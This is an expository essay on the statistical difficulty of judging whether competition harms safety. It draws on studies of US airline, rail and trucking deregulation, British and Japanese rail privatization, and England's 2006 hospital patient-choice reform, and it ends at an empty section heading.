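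Another remedy is to count non-fatal accidents, which gave Rose eight times as many events as fatal accidents alone. She argues that the same process probably produces both kinds. But the two can follow different trends. US airlines had 569 accidents from 1983 to 2000 and 564 from 2001 to 2017, while fatal accidents fell from 71 to 23.

Many non-fatal accidents also have little to do with how careful an airline is. *Turbulence Accidents and NTSB Research Update* (Doble, 2018) lists turbulence as the defining event in 34% of US airline accidents. These events typically count as accidents because someone in the cabin is seriously injured. If competition raises the risk of all other accidents by 20% but does not affect turbulence accidents, the total rises by only 13%, and detecting that rise takes about 960 accidents. Including turbulence therefore weakens the study, because a researcher who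 left it out would need only 432 of the other accidents, which occur among about 650 accidents of all kinds.

Incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident, are far more common than accidents. The airlines Rose studied reported 87 per million departures from 1981 to 1986, so a study could collect 432 incidents in about 5 million departures, less than a year of American flying. But incident counts, like counts of workplace violations, depend partly on how many events come to light, while accidents are hard to hide. Rose notes that careful airlines may report more of their incidents. New software that automatically reported aircraft flying too close together seems to have increased the number of recorded near-collisions in the mid-1980s, whether or not more of them happened. In Rose's results, international flights had only 1% to 5% of the incidents expected on comparable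 domestic flights, which she attributes at least partly to poor reporting.

Collecting more reports does not fix this, because it only makes a misleading count more precise. Even if incidents were reported perfectly, researchers would still not know whether the causes of minor events also cause disasters.

### How Barnett handles very small counts

In 2017 about four billion passengers took scheduled flights, and accidents killed seven of them. Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, asks whether this means flying has become equally safe everywhere. He pools data from 2008 to 2017 rather than judging from one year.

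He also measures risk in a way that keeps large crashes from dominating. His "death risk per flight" is the chance of dying on a flight chosen at random. Each crash is weighted by the share of passengers it kills, so a crash that kills everyone aboard counts as 1 whether the aircraft was full or nearly empty, and a crash that kills 28 of 280 people counts as 0.1. If those two crashes happened among 11 million flights, the risk would be 1.1 in 11 million, or 1 in 10 million.

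The measure has a flaw that Barnett says took him 40 years to recognize. Aircraft that had fatal accidents carried 62 passengers on average, compared with 102 on all scheduled flights, so a randomly chosen flight is riskier than the flight of a randomly chosen passenger. He now prefers deaths per passenger boarding, although a single crash of a large, full aircraft can then strongly affect the result again.

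Because most countries have too few crashes to judge individually, Barnett sorts them into three groups and tests whether the differences within each group are larger than chance would produce. He calls tests based on the number of deaths "all but useless", since a few big crashes decide the result, and instead uses the share of passengers killed in each crash. The traditional rich countries differed from each other less than expected by chance alone. In the other two groups, the differences were larger than chance would produce. China had done much better than other advancing nations, with a risk of 1 in 65.2 million flights against their 1 in 4.8 million, and Eastern Europe had no deaths. Barnett then moved both into the safest group.

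This makes good use of scarce data, but it has a weakness. Barnett used the same decade to sort the countries and to measure the groups' risks, so a country that was just lucky would be placed in a safer group and make the gap between the groups look wider. Later years provide a fairer test. From 2018 to 2022 the countries in the two safer groups had 153 passenger deaths, 123 of them in a single crash in China, and both groups had a risk of about 1 in 80 million boardings. The deaths came from seven accidents. With a count of seven, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of accidents runs from 2.8 to 14.4, so the underlying accident risk in those countries could have been less than half the observed rate, or twice as high.

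## Separating competition from safety regulation, technology and long-term trends

Even when a study covers many accidents, its explanation for a change in their number can be wrong. American airlines had 387 accidents from 1968 to 1978, the year Congress deregulated them, and 237 in the next eleven years. Bylow and Savage (1991), in *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities*, report that the rate fell from 6.5 to 3.5 accidents per million departures. Such a drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but deregulation may not have caused it either, and may even have slowed a decline that had other causes.

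### What the 1978 Act changed

Before 1978 a federal agency called the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from firms that wanted to offer scheduled domestic flights and granted none, according to *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a 2001 U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission review of what other industries' experience might mean for nuclear plants. The Airline Deregulation Act phased out the board's controls, so airlines could set their own fares and routes, and new firms could enter the industry.

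But as the economist McKenzie (1991) writes in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, "safety was never deregulated." Another agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), went on certifying and inspecting airlines. The record after 1978 is therefore evidence about stronger competition under existing safety rules. It cannot show what airlines would have done without safety inspections.

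### Comparing before and after

The simplest method assumes that, without deregulation, airlines would have continued to have 6.5 accidents per million departures. That is hard to believe, because the rate had been falling for years. The midpoints of the two periods are eleven years apart, and a steady decline of 5.5% a year would lower the rate from 6.5 to 3.5 in that time.

Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, calculates that accidents per departure fell by 5.6% a year in the 1960s and 8.2% a year in the 1970s. If the slower decline had continued, the rate in the period after 1978 would have been about 3.4, almost exactly the actual rate. The faster decline would have brought it down to about 2.5, so the trend would leave more than a quarter of the accidents after 1978 unexplained. The raw record doesn't show which rate of decline would have continued.

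### Extending the earlier trend

A better method estimates the trend before deregulation and asks whether later accidents departed from it. In symbols,

ln(r) = a + bt + dD

where r is the accident rate in year t, b is the trend, and D is 0 before deregulation and 1 afterwards. The logarithm makes b roughly the percentage change per year. If deregulation made no difference, d should be close to zero.

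Rose ran this kind of analysis on data from 1955 to 1990 and found no significant effect of deregulation, either sudden or gradual. Accident rates after 1978 stayed close to the line she fitted to the data from 1955 to 1977. They were slightly above it from 1987 to 1990, but four years are too few to tell a real change from chance.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, so the answer depends on the years and measure used to define that trend. Savage repeated Rose's analysis with data up to 1996 and agreed with her. He then extended a line fitted only to the years 1960 to 1978, and total accidents, which levelled off after 1978, ended up far above it. The starting year probably explains part of the difference, because the accident rate barely fell in the 1950s, which makes a line that begins in 1955 flatter.

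Deaths per passenger-mile, however, stayed near their old trend until several bad crashes in the mid-1990s. But the average journey had grown from 825 to 990 miles. Most of the danger is in taking off and landing, so longer flights lower deaths per passenger-mile even if each flight is as risky as before.

Small differences between assumed trends add up over time. Suppose one researcher believes that accidents would have fallen by 5% a year without deregulation, and another believes 7%. After ten years, the first expects 24% more accidents than the second. If the actual number matches the first researcher's expectation, the first will report that deregulation had no effect, and the second will report that it substantially increased risk.

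Barnett and his colleague Mary Higgins instead used the risk on airlines that already existed in 1978 as a stand-in for the risk all passengers would have faced without deregulation. As Rose reports, they found that the risk of death on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. On the established airlines, it was only 1 in 11.8 million in the later period, so they concluded that new airlines had made the average flight about 60% riskier.

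McKenzie objects that this assumes deregulation did not improve the safety of the older airlines, which flew much more after 1978 and may have become safer with experience. The board might also have let in some new airlines anyway, since it had begun to relax its controls. The new airlines' poor record came from just three fatal accidents.

### Looking at maintenance directly

Researchers can also check whether airlines skimped on maintenance. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Kennet studied the histories of 42 jet engines between 1964 and 1988, including hundreds of workshop visits and roughly 100 in-flight shutdowns. After deregulation, airlines ran their engines significantly longer between overhauls, but the engines did not fail more often, and one of the two types failed significantly less often.

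A reduction in maintenance is weak evidence that safety declined. Kennet suggests that airlines may have done better work at each maintenance visit while paying less attention to minor problems between visits. Fewer overhauls also give mechanics fewer chances to make a mistake.

His study is still a before-and-after comparison. He adjusted for improved engine models and differences between airlines, but not for engine age, and maintenance methods may have improved for reasons unrelated to deregulation. Data on 42 engines also cannot show that every airline behaved well. Eastern Air Lines was fined $9.5 million for maintenance violations in 1985 and 1986, and later admitted to some of the charges that its staff had falsified records and let badly maintained aircraft fly. Investigators traced no accidents to these violations, and Eastern had been financially weak before deregulation.

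Oster and Zorn sorted accidents by the event that set them off. If airlines had neglected maintenance, accidents that began with equipment failure should have fallen less than others. According to Rose, these accidents fell by 71% per departure between 1970–78 and 1979–85, compared with 54% for all accidents. Accidents that airlines can do little about, such as those due to weather, serve as a rough comparison group. The comparison is fair only if technical progress reduced both kinds equally. More reliable engines reduce accidents from equipment failure but not from weather, so they could have hidden some neglect of maintenance.

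### What else changed

Technology had driven much of the earlier progress. In the 1960s and 1970s airlines replaced older aircraft with jets, and air traffic control improved. Savage writes that progress then slowed, and that in 1996 the domestic fleet still relied on the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s as in 1980.

The FAA was losing staff as its work increased. The number of airlines flying large jets rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. An FAA official admitted that certifying airlines had left routine inspections "mostly" undone. In 1981 the government also dismissed nearly 10,000 air traffic controllers who had gone on strike. Their absence may have made crowded airspace more dangerous, but together with a recession it also seems to have delayed the growth in traffic.

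It is not obvious whether a study should remove the effect of the inspector shortage. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, treat safety as the result of firms' economic incentives, government surveillance, and infrastructure such as runways and air traffic control. Deregulation changed the incentives, and the government failed to expand surveillance and infrastructure to match. Moses and Savage would blame any resulting harm on the government, not on competition.

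That division makes sense for someone who wants to know the effect of competition alone. But a legislator deciding whether to open a market needs the total effect, including that of the government's probable failure to hire enough inspectors. Only part of the FAA's inspector shortage belongs in that total, because the agency's staff cuts began in the early 1970s, before deregulation.

Deregulation also moved passengers from large jets to commuter airlines, which flew smaller aircraft to smaller towns. From 1979 to 1985 these airlines had 1.27 deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 on the largest jet airlines. The gap shrinks on closer inspection. The 20 largest commuter airlines, which usually replaced the jets, had 0.67 deaths per million boardings, and their flights made fewer stops on the way. Rose multiplies the risk of each flight by the average number of take-offs per trip:

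- Jet: 0.38 × 1.59 = 0.60 deaths per million trips
- Large commuter airline: 0.67 × 1.30 = 0.87 deaths per million trips

The commuter trip was therefore about 45% more dangerous, rather than more than three times as dangerous.

Commuter airlines later became much safer, but this is hard to credit to competition alone. The FAA tightened its training, maintenance and equipment rules for these airlines in 1978, the year Congress passed the Deregulation Act, so the new rules are a confounder. As traffic grew, the airlines also replaced many piston-engined aircraft with larger and safer turboprops. Deregulation contributed to that growth, so the new aircraft were partly a result of competition.

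### Lives saved on the road

Airline accident rates don't count the deaths avoided when people fly instead of driving. In the late 1980s, about 12.8 people died per billion passenger-miles in cars, and about 0.27 in airliners. At those rates, if cheap fares move a billion passenger-miles from the road to the air, they save about 12 or 13 lives, even if flying becomes no safer.

Bylow and Savage estimated how many lives deregulation saved by reducing driving. They first calculated that it had lowered fares by 8.6% and increased the number of flights by 6.7%, although the second estimate was not statistically significant. They then used national data from 1965 to 1988 to estimate how fares and flights affect driving between cities, and concluded that deregulation had reduced it by 2.2%. This would save 275 lives a year at average road death rates, or 400 at the higher rates of rural roads.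 But airline passengers tend to be safer drivers than average, partly because few of them are under 25, so the researchers lowered their estimate to between 200 and 300.

Other estimates vary much more widely. McKenzie and Warner estimated that deregulation saved about 1,700 lives a year, by attributing a 3.9% drop in car travel to it. Rose finds this implausible because, with two people in each car, 86 billion passenger-miles a year would have switched from cars to planes, while all airline travel grew by only about 70 billion between 1975 and 1980. Moses and Savage add that the oil crises of the 1970s may have changed how people drove.

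McKenzie made a more cautious calculation using an FAA assumption that only 5% of additional air travel replaces driving, and estimated that the reduction in driving saved 27 lives a year. This is still more than the 9 to 12 additional deaths a year in the air that Savage attributes to new airlines, financially weak airlines and the shift to commuter flights. Savage's estimate is also crude, but the comparison makes it likely that deregulation saved lives overall.

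After Congress deregulated both railways and trucking, some freight moved from rail to road, which is more dangerous. In his 2003 paper, Savage cites an estimate that this shift caused between 30 and 230 additional deaths a year. A study of trains alone, or of crashes per truck-mile, would miss these deaths.

### Railways and trucks

American railways became more dangerous before deregulation. In the 1960s they were losing money and neglected their track, and derailments increased. In 1970 Congress gave the Federal Railroad Administration the power to set and enforce safety rules. It loosened price controls in 1976 and went further in 1980. According to Savage, accidents caused by defective track rose by two-thirds per mile between 1975 and 1978, then fell to a quarter of their peak.

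The railways credited the fall in accidents to deregulation, which had restored their finances and allowed them to repair their track. Annual capital spending on track grew fivefold, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The safety regulator credited its own inspections. The early timing supports the regulator's explanation, because inspections increased sharply after 1978, when accidents began to fall, while spending did not rise sharply until 1982. From then until the mid-1990s, however, inspections and spending moved so closely together that their effects are hard to separate statistically. Both may have been necessary, since an inspector's order to repair a track achieves little if the railway cannot pay for the work.

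Railways also spent less time sorting wagons in yards, where most collisions and derailments happen. Deregulation freed railways to compete with trucks on price, but it did not increase the number of competing railways. The number of major railways fell from more than 40 in 1980 to seven. Their safety record is therefore better evidence about the benefits of money and inspection than about the effects of having more competitors.

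Congress deregulated interstate trucking in 1980, and many small firms with poor safety records entered the market. Congress then passed safety laws in 1982, 1984 and 1986 that tightened vehicle standards, created a uniform license for commercial drivers and paid for more inspections. In the two decades after deregulation, truck traffic doubled while the number of fatal crashes stayed about the same.

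All road traffic became safer in this period because of seat belts, better emergency care and less drunk driving. Savage therefore compares trucks with all vehicles and finds that trucks' fatal crash rate fell faster. But this comparison cannot remove the effect of the new truck safety laws, so it measures the combined effect of competition and the government's response to it.

### Railways in Britain and Japan

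The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), by Andrew Evans, examines the sale or deregulation of railways in several countries. Evans found little research to draw on. He describes an earlier review that searched for studies of how privatization affects health and safety in any industry. Only 11 of the 13,532 possible studies it identified met its standards.

Britain began to privatize its railways in 1994, and Evans extended the trends of the previous 27 years to estimate how many accidents to expect afterwards. There were fewer fatal accidents to individuals, such as people struck by trains, than the trend predicted: 209 in nine years instead of 319. Fatal train collisions and derailments were too rare to show whether safety had changed: there were 9 in ten years instead of the predicted 10.8, and the margin of error was wide enough to include either a large improvement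 or considerable harm. These collisions and derailments killed 59 people instead of the expected 40 or so, but 31 of the deaths occurred in a single collision at Ladbroke Grove in London.

Critics of privatization have argued that the old state railway would have avoided that collision. Evans accepts that this is plausible, but points out that the state railway might have had other accidents instead. Investigators can study only the crashes that happened, not those a reform prevented, so judging a reform by individual crashes makes it look worse than it was.

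In Japan, train accidents per kilometer had been falling by 5% a year before privatization in 1987. Evans found that afterwards they were slightly below the level expected if that trend had continued, but the difference was not statistically significant. High-speed lines, which have very few accidents, carried a growing share of the trains, so he repeated the analysis without them and again found no sign of harm.

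These results concern a change of ownership as much as competition, and the safety regulators changed too. Britain's railway inspectorate grew from about 35 people in the 1980s to about 70 just before privatization. This growth may have prevented harm that privatization would otherwise have caused.

### Could the trend have hidden harm?

Critics of airline deregulation can accept the accident figures and still argue that competition did harm. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission also concludes that long-term progress may have masked such harm. Among pilots newly hired by major airlines, the share with less than 2,000 hours of flying experience rose from 1% in 1983 to 13% in 1986. Between 1979–85 and 1986–88, the rate of accidents due to equipment failure rose by about half and the rate due to pilot error doubled, although both remained below their levels before deregulation. If the strike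 and the recession delayed the growth in traffic, harm from deregulation should have appeared at about this time. Reports of near collisions between aircraft also rose, from 311 in 1982 to 1,058 in 1987.

Defenders reply that near-collisions are a poor measure. McKenzie notes that reports fell to 456 by 1990, fewer than in 1978, and that their number depends on media attention and the risk of punishment. When the government stopped granting immunity to pilots who reported near-collisions, the count dropped from 1,350 in 1971 to 231 in 1972.

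Savage attributes the levelling-off of accidents after 1978 mainly to the pause in technical progress. Blaming deregulation would require showing that it held technology back. He doubts that it did, because the existing jets were very successful and, with or without deregulation, cheaper fuel gave airlines less reason to replace them. He also notes that accident rates were not unusual between 1978 and 1984, when inspection was weakest. But he thinks the country was lucky that none of the airlines about to go out of business had a major crash in those years.

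The reform's defenders have the better case against a large and immediate rise in accidents, but they cannot exclude a modest one. Researchers do not know the trend exactly, and even if they did, ten years of data from before the reform and ten from after would probably be too little to detect a 20% rise.

### What a comparison group would add

A difference-in-differences study would measure the trend instead of guessing it. Suppose a researcher found foreign airlines that flew the same kinds of jets but still had regulated fares. The invented figures below show accidents per million departures.

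| | Before | After | Fall | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deregulated airlines | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Regulated airlines | 12 | 7 | 5 | 42% |

The regulated airlines' accident rate fell more in accidents per million departures, which suggests that deregulation did harm, but the deregulated airlines' rate fell more in percentage terms. Percentages are the better choice if new technology removes the same share of every airline's risk, though the researcher should justify that assumption before seeing the results.

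Comparing American airlines with foreign ones would not separate the effects of deregulation from those of the American controllers' strike and the shortage of FAA inspectors, because foreign airlines would not have experienced either. American airlines that stayed under the old rules would have made a better comparison, but Congress deregulated airlines nationwide, so there were none.

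## Patients who choose their hospital

The English hospital reform of 2006 also covered a whole country at once, but researchers still had something close to a comparison group. The right to choose a hospital matters a good deal in Manchester but very little in a district with only one hospital within reach, so researchers could compare the two kinds of place. Hospital studies face a difficulty that studies of airline crashes don't, because a patient's health strongly affects whether the patient survives an operation, and the reform changed which patients went to which hospital.

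### How choice changes the mix of patients

If a city hospital has always treated sicker patients than a country hospital, difference-in-differences removes the resulting gap in death rates, because the gap exists both before and after the reform. The method fails when the reform changes which hospitals patients go to.

In this invented example, two equally good hospitals, one in a city and one in the country, each perform 1,000 operations a year. At both, 10% of frail patients and 1% of robust patients die. Only the city hospital has rivals nearby. After the reform, 100 frail patients from the country travel to the city hospital, and 100 robust patients from the city go to the country hospital, where the queue is shorter.

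| | Frail patients | Robust patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City hospital, before | 200 | 800 | 28 | 2.8% |
| City hospital, after | 300 | 700 | 37 | 3.7% |
| Country hospital, before | 200 | 800 | 28 | 2.8% |
| Country hospital, after | 100 | 900 | 19 | 1.9% |

Care has not changed at either hospital, and a total of 56 patients die in each year. But the city hospital's death rate has risen by 0.9 percentage points and the country hospital's has fallen by 0.9, so a difference-in-differences study would report that competition raised mortality by 1.8 points. If the frail patients had traveled the other way, the same study would report that competition lowered mortality.

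*Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2020) reports that the share of hip-replacement patients who went to their nearest hospital fell from just under 70% in 2002 to just over 46% in 2010. Private hospitals performed 1.3% of NHS-funded hip replacements in 2005 and 13.6% in 2010, and their patients tended to be healthier. The paper cites research that found that when a private hospital opened near an NHS one, the NHS hospital ended up with sicker patients, who stayed longer after surgery. Some of this sorting may reflect private hospitals' preference for simple cases as well as patients' own choices.

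Researchers can adjust for whatever the hospital recorded, such as age, sex and other illnesses. But records leave out much that a family doctor can see, such as whether a man of 75 still walks to the shops. Recording habits can also change once hospitals receive a set payment for each type of case, because they then have a reason to record every illness that might put a patient in a better-paid category. If a hospital starts recording diabetes that it used to ignore, its patients look sicker on paper, and its adjusted death rate falls even though treatment has not improved.

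### The reform, and why researchers turned to heart attacks

Before 2006, family doctors mostly sent patients to a local hospital that had a contract with the local health authority. From January 2006 they had to offer patients who needed planned treatment a choice of at least four hospitals, and from April 2008 patients could choose any hospital in England that met NHS standards and accepted the NHS price. An online booking system showed waiting times, and a website launched in 2007 added death and infection rates. The government had been phasing in fixed prices per treatment since 2003, so a hospital that lost patients now lost income. Managers had reason to care about this because the government could replace them if their hospital did badly and gave successful hospitals more freedom over their money.

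The fixed prices eventually covered emergencies too, but the right to choose a hospital did not. An ambulance takes a heart-attack patient to the nearest suitable hospital, and the patient has little say. Economists used heart attacks to judge the reform because a hospital's reputation cannot attract sicker patients if patients do not choose where they go. Heart attacks are also common and often fatal, so studies have many deaths to analyse. In 2008, 11.7% of heart-attack patients died within 30 days, compared with 0.2% of patients who had a planned hip replacement.

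Hospitals were competing for hip and cataract patients, so heart-attack deaths show the effect of that competition only if it also changed emergency care. A study of hip patients directly measures care that hospitals were competing to provide, but it has to account for the fact that sicker and healthier patients may choose different hospitals. Much of the argument about the reform is over which of these problems is worse.

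### Two studies that found fewer deaths

In the published version of their study (2011), Cooper and colleagues analyzed 433,325 heart-attack patients admitted between 2002 and 2008. They drew a circle around each of 7,742 family-doctor practices, wide enough to include 95% of the journeys its patients made for five common planned procedures. They measured how evenly the hospitals inside each circle shared those procedures. Their index of competition is ln(N), where N is the number of equal-sized hospitals that would produce the same concentration. It is 0 for a monopoly, 0.69 for two equal hospitals and 1.39 for four.

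Heart-attack deaths were falling everywhere, from 15.6% of patients in 2002 to 12.0% in 2008. The researchers asked whether the fall sped up after mid-2006, and whether it sped up more where the index was higher. Simplified, their model is

change in the yearly trend = a + b × ln(N)

Their estimate of b is −0.56 percentage points a year. The heart-attack death rate therefore fell by about 0.39 points (0.56 × 0.69) more each year in an area with four equal hospitals than in an area with two. They calculate that the reform prevented roughly 300 heart-attack deaths a year.

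The design depends on deaths having fallen at the same pace in more and less competitive areas before 2006. They had when the researchers measured concentration with their preferred index. But on three of the seven alternative measures, deaths had been falling significantly more slowly in competitive areas, so some of the later gain may have been those areas catching up. When the researchers estimated each year separately, only the drop in 2007 was statistically significant. The reform may have taken a year to work, but something else that happened in cities in 2007 could also explain the drop.

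In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010) compared the financial years 2003 and 2007 at 162 hospitals (about 120 to 130 for heart attacks). They measured competition with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index based on the hospitals patients would be expected to use given factors such as distance and hospital size, so that a hospital's quality could not affect its score. After the reform, a market that was 10% less concentrated had a heart-attack death rate 2.46% lower, or about a third of a percentage point. Deaths from all causes also fell, though much less, and patients went home sooner, with no measurable change in spending.

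This study's main strength is that it covers outcomes besides heart attacks. Its heart-attack result is less solid than the headline suggests. Without adjustments for patients' age, staffing and local health, the estimated effect on deaths in hospital was less than half as large and not statistically significant. The adjustments include 36 variables for age and sex, which is a lot for so few hospitals, each observed twice. A second measure, which also counted deaths after patients had gone home, remained significant without the adjustments.

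The benefit also looks smaller given how little markets changed. Average concentration fell by less than 3% between 2003 and 2007, and the researchers calculate that a change of that size would lower hospital deaths by about 0.2%.

The two studies agree closely. For a typical difference in competition, Gaynor and his co-authors estimate a fall of 0.33 percentage points a year, and Cooper and colleagues estimate 0.31. But both teams used the same national hospital records for overlapping years, so anything else that improved heart care in competitive areas at that time would have biased both estimates.

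### The dispute in the Lancet

The research became famous because Prime Minister David Cameron used it while trying to pass a bill that would extend competition in the NHS. According to Queen Mary, University of London, he based his statement that competition can make things work better for patients on the study by Cooper and colleagues. The public-health researcher Allyson Pollock, then at that university, and ten co-authors attacked the study in the medical journal the Lancet, in an article titled *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives* (Pollock, Macfarlane and colleagues, 2011). Three of them extended the attack in a blog post the next year, and the economists answered both times.

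The economists studied heart attacks because these patients do not choose their hospital. A study of patients who do choose would have been open to the selection problem. The objection quoted by Pollock, Macfarlane and Greener (2012) therefore fails. In it, Roger Boyle, the government's own head of heart policy, called it "bizarre" to study a condition in which patients have virtually no choice.

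**The critics' most important objection is that competition for hip operations has no way of affecting deaths from heart attacks.** Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues replied that hospitals that had to compete for planned operations became better managed, and that better-managed hospitals save more heart-attack patients. They could cite some evidence. Bloom, Propper and two co-authors had interviewed 161 senior staff at 100 hospitals and scored how well each was managed. Heart-attack mortality was 0.66 percentage points lower at hospitals whose scores were higher by a typical amount.

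Bloom's team tested whether competition improved management by using differences in the number of rival hospitals that arose for political reasons. Closing a hospital loses votes, so areas with closely fought parliamentary seats tend to keep more hospitals open. The team found that hospitals with more rivals for this reason were better managed.

Competition could therefore have affected heart-attack deaths, but nobody observed hospitals changing their care in response to it. In the earlier version of their paper, Cooper and colleagues suggested that competition may have led hospitals to give clot-dissolving drugs sooner or to adopt angioplasty (opening a blocked artery with a small balloon) faster, but said their data could not show whether this happened. The critics are also right that heart-attack deaths are a weak guide to the quality of a whole hospital. Cooper and colleagues report a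 correlation of 0.33 between hospitals' heart-attack mortality and their overall mortality, so either one accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other.

One objection is that too few patients knew they had a choice, since about half remembered being offered one. The economists have the better case on this point. They answered that a hospital that might lose half its patients has plenty of reason to improve, even if few leave. Gaynor and his co-authors had also found that hospitals with low death rates gained more patients after the reform than hospitals with high ones.

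**Heart care was improving anyway.** Better prevention and the spread of angioplasty explain the national decline in deaths, which the economists never denied. A nationwide improvement cannot explain why deaths fell faster in competitive areas, although a new treatment that reached those areas first could. Bloom, Cooper and colleagues point out in *A response to Pollock et al. (2011)* that one team had adjusted for whether each patient had an angioplasty. The other had adjusted for how well each hospital delivered several heart treatments, and its estimate of competition's effect grew.

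That answers much of the objection, but the adjustment is hard to interpret. Researchers should remove the effect of angioplasty if it spread through cities for reasons unrelated to competition. But if hospitals adopted it because they were competing, removing its effect also removes part of the effect of competition.

**City patients live closer to hospitals.** The critics, quoted in Seddon's *The Whitehall Effect*, argue that at best the study shows better survival among people with many hospitals nearby. A permanent advantage would have existed before 2006 too, so it cannot explain a change in the trend, but an advantage that grew after 2006 could. Cooper and colleagues tested for a growing advantage and found that deaths did not fall significantly faster in cities as such. But the margin of error was wide enough to include a city effect as large as their main result. In a more persuasive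 check, they replaced competition between hospitals with competition between secondary schools, which is also greater in densely populated places, and the effect disappeared.

The economists measured competition in 13 ways and got similar results each time, which counts against the objection that they tried analyses until one worked and hid the failures. The results are weaker evidence than 13 separate confirmations, though, because some of the measures are closely related. Three of the main alternatives (a fixed radius, a half-hour drive and predicted patient flows) have correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with each other, so they were very likely to give similar results.

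**Hospitals may have changed how they recorded patients.** The critics raised this objection mainly against a later paper on length of stay. The economists replied that they had grouped several codes for each operation. They also argued that manipulation could produce their results only if it had increased just after the reform and mostly in competitive areas. That is possible, because hospitals with more rivals had more reason to look good and to earn more per patient. In *How useful is competition in improving hospital performance?* (2014), Nick Black, a professor of health services research, calls it dubious to assume that hospitals identify heart attacks consistently and that adjusted death rates are free of the effects of differences between patients.

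A reader who commented on the economists' reply objected that competition did not begin all at once in 2006. Fixed prices, private clinics and waiting-time targets were all introduced in stages over several years. A study that dates the change to mid-2006 may therefore credit patient choice alone with the combined effect of all these reforms.

Each side also accused the other of political bias. Bloom and colleagues pointed out that the critics had not objected when Propper's team, using similar data and methods, found that competition in the 1990s led to more deaths. The complaint about inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the estimates for 2006 are right.

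### A second look at emergencies

In *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (2018), Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues studied the same question using data up to 2010. They looked at three emergencies instead of one: 288,279 heart attacks, 91,005 hip fractures and 214,103 strokes. They counted deaths within 30 days, in hospital or elsewhere, among patients aged 35 to 74.

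They also dealt with two weaknesses of the earlier work. They adjusted for the type of heart attack, because some types are much deadlier than others and the mix can change. They also let the effect of each patient characteristic differ before and after 2006. If hospitals began to record mild as well as severe diabetes, for example, patients recorded as diabetic after 2006 would be less ill, on average, than those recorded before, and a study that treated the two groups alike would make hospitals look better than they were.

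For hip fractures, the reform lowered the risk of death by 0.62 percentage points at a hospital with an average number of rivals, which is substantial relative to the average risk of 3.5%. But the 95% confidence interval, 0.01 to 1.22, barely excludes zero. And because three conditions were tested, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one significant result even if the reform had no effect on any of them. The estimates for heart attacks and strokes also suggested fewer deaths but were not significant.

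This did not refute the earlier heart-attack studies. In their 2020 paper, Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani measured competition within each medical specialty instead of across all planned care, and they did find fewer heart-attack deaths. The result seems to depend on choices on which careful researchers can disagree. None of these studies found that the reform increased emergency deaths.

### Correcting for illness that nobody recorded

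The 2020 paper is mainly about the patients whom hospitals were competing for. It covers hip replacements, knee replacements and coronary bypass operations from 2002 to 2010, and its main measure of poor quality is an emergency return to hospital within 28 days of going home. Because these patients could choose, the researchers had to allow for hidden differences in how ill they were. Their method, called a control function, works like this:

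1. They predict where each patient will go, mainly from the distances between the patient's home and the hospitals. Suppose that 90% of people in a village are likely to use Northfield, which is close by, and 10% Southfield, which is far away.
2. They subtract the prediction from what the patient did. A villager who goes to Southfield gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for Southfield and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for Northfield. These numbers, called residuals, show how surprising the choice was. Someone who passes the nearest hospital may have a reason that the records do not show, such as a complicated illness.
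3. They add the residuals to the model that predicts emergency returns, alongside age, recorded illnesses and the number of rivals. If patients who made surprising choices return more often than others with the same records, the model attributes the difference to hidden illness and not to the hospital.
4. They test whether the residuals help to predict returns at all. If they don't, hidden selection is probably not a problem.

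A hypothetical example shows what the third step does. Before the reform, Southfield hospital treats only local patients, and 5% of them are readmitted as emergencies. After the reform, half its patients come from far away, and the overall rate is 7%. This rise of 2 percentage points looks like a decline in quality. But the rate is 5.5% for local patients and 8.5% for distant ones, even though their records look similar. Both groups have the same surgeons, so the model attributes the 3-point gap to illness that the records don't show. Only the rise from 5% to 5.5% among local patients remains as a sign of worse care.

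In the real data the residuals did matter, and the correction worked in the opposite direction, making the reform look worse. It raised the estimated harm by about a fifth for hips and doubled it for knees. Hospitals with many rivals had apparently been receiving patients who were healthier than their records suggested. This is a little odd, because some kinds of recorded illness had increased more at those hospitals. At the least, researchers cannot infer the direction of hidden selection from the selection visible in patients' records.

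In the corrected estimates, the reform raised emergency returns after hip replacement by 0.57 percentage points, from about 5.7%, at a hospital with the average number of rivals compared with one that had none. With some 45,000 hip replacements a year, that would mean around 250 more emergency returns annually. For knee replacements, the rise was 0.30 points, from a rate below 2%. The study found no effect on bypass patients.

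The corrected estimates depend on the assumption that distance affects where patients go but not how well they recover. People who need dialysis every week might move closer to a hospital, but few would do so for a single hip operation. The researchers also adjusted for poverty and disability in each neighborhood, in case people living far from hospitals differ from those nearby. The assumption seems reasonable here, though nobody can test it directly. The uncorrected estimates, which do not rely on it, also show harm.

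Competition seems to have helped in emergencies but made hip surgery worse. Moscelli and his co-authors think this is because the fixed price was too low to make extra patients worth attracting. By their rough calculation, hospitals lost more on each hip or knee patient than on each bypass patient. Waiting times for these operations rose by about 6% for each additional rival, and patients went home sooner, which may have caused some of the returns to hospital.

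Hospitals may also have moved effort from one kind of patient to another. The same departments, and often the same surgeons, treat hip fractures and perform planned hip replacements. Fracture deaths fell while returns after planned operations rose. Across hospitals, the researchers found little relation between the quality of emergency care and of planned care, and the few significant correlations were negative. This is the best evidence in support of the critics in the Lancet, because improvement in emergency care did not carry over to the operations that hospitals were competing for.

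### Other measures and newer work

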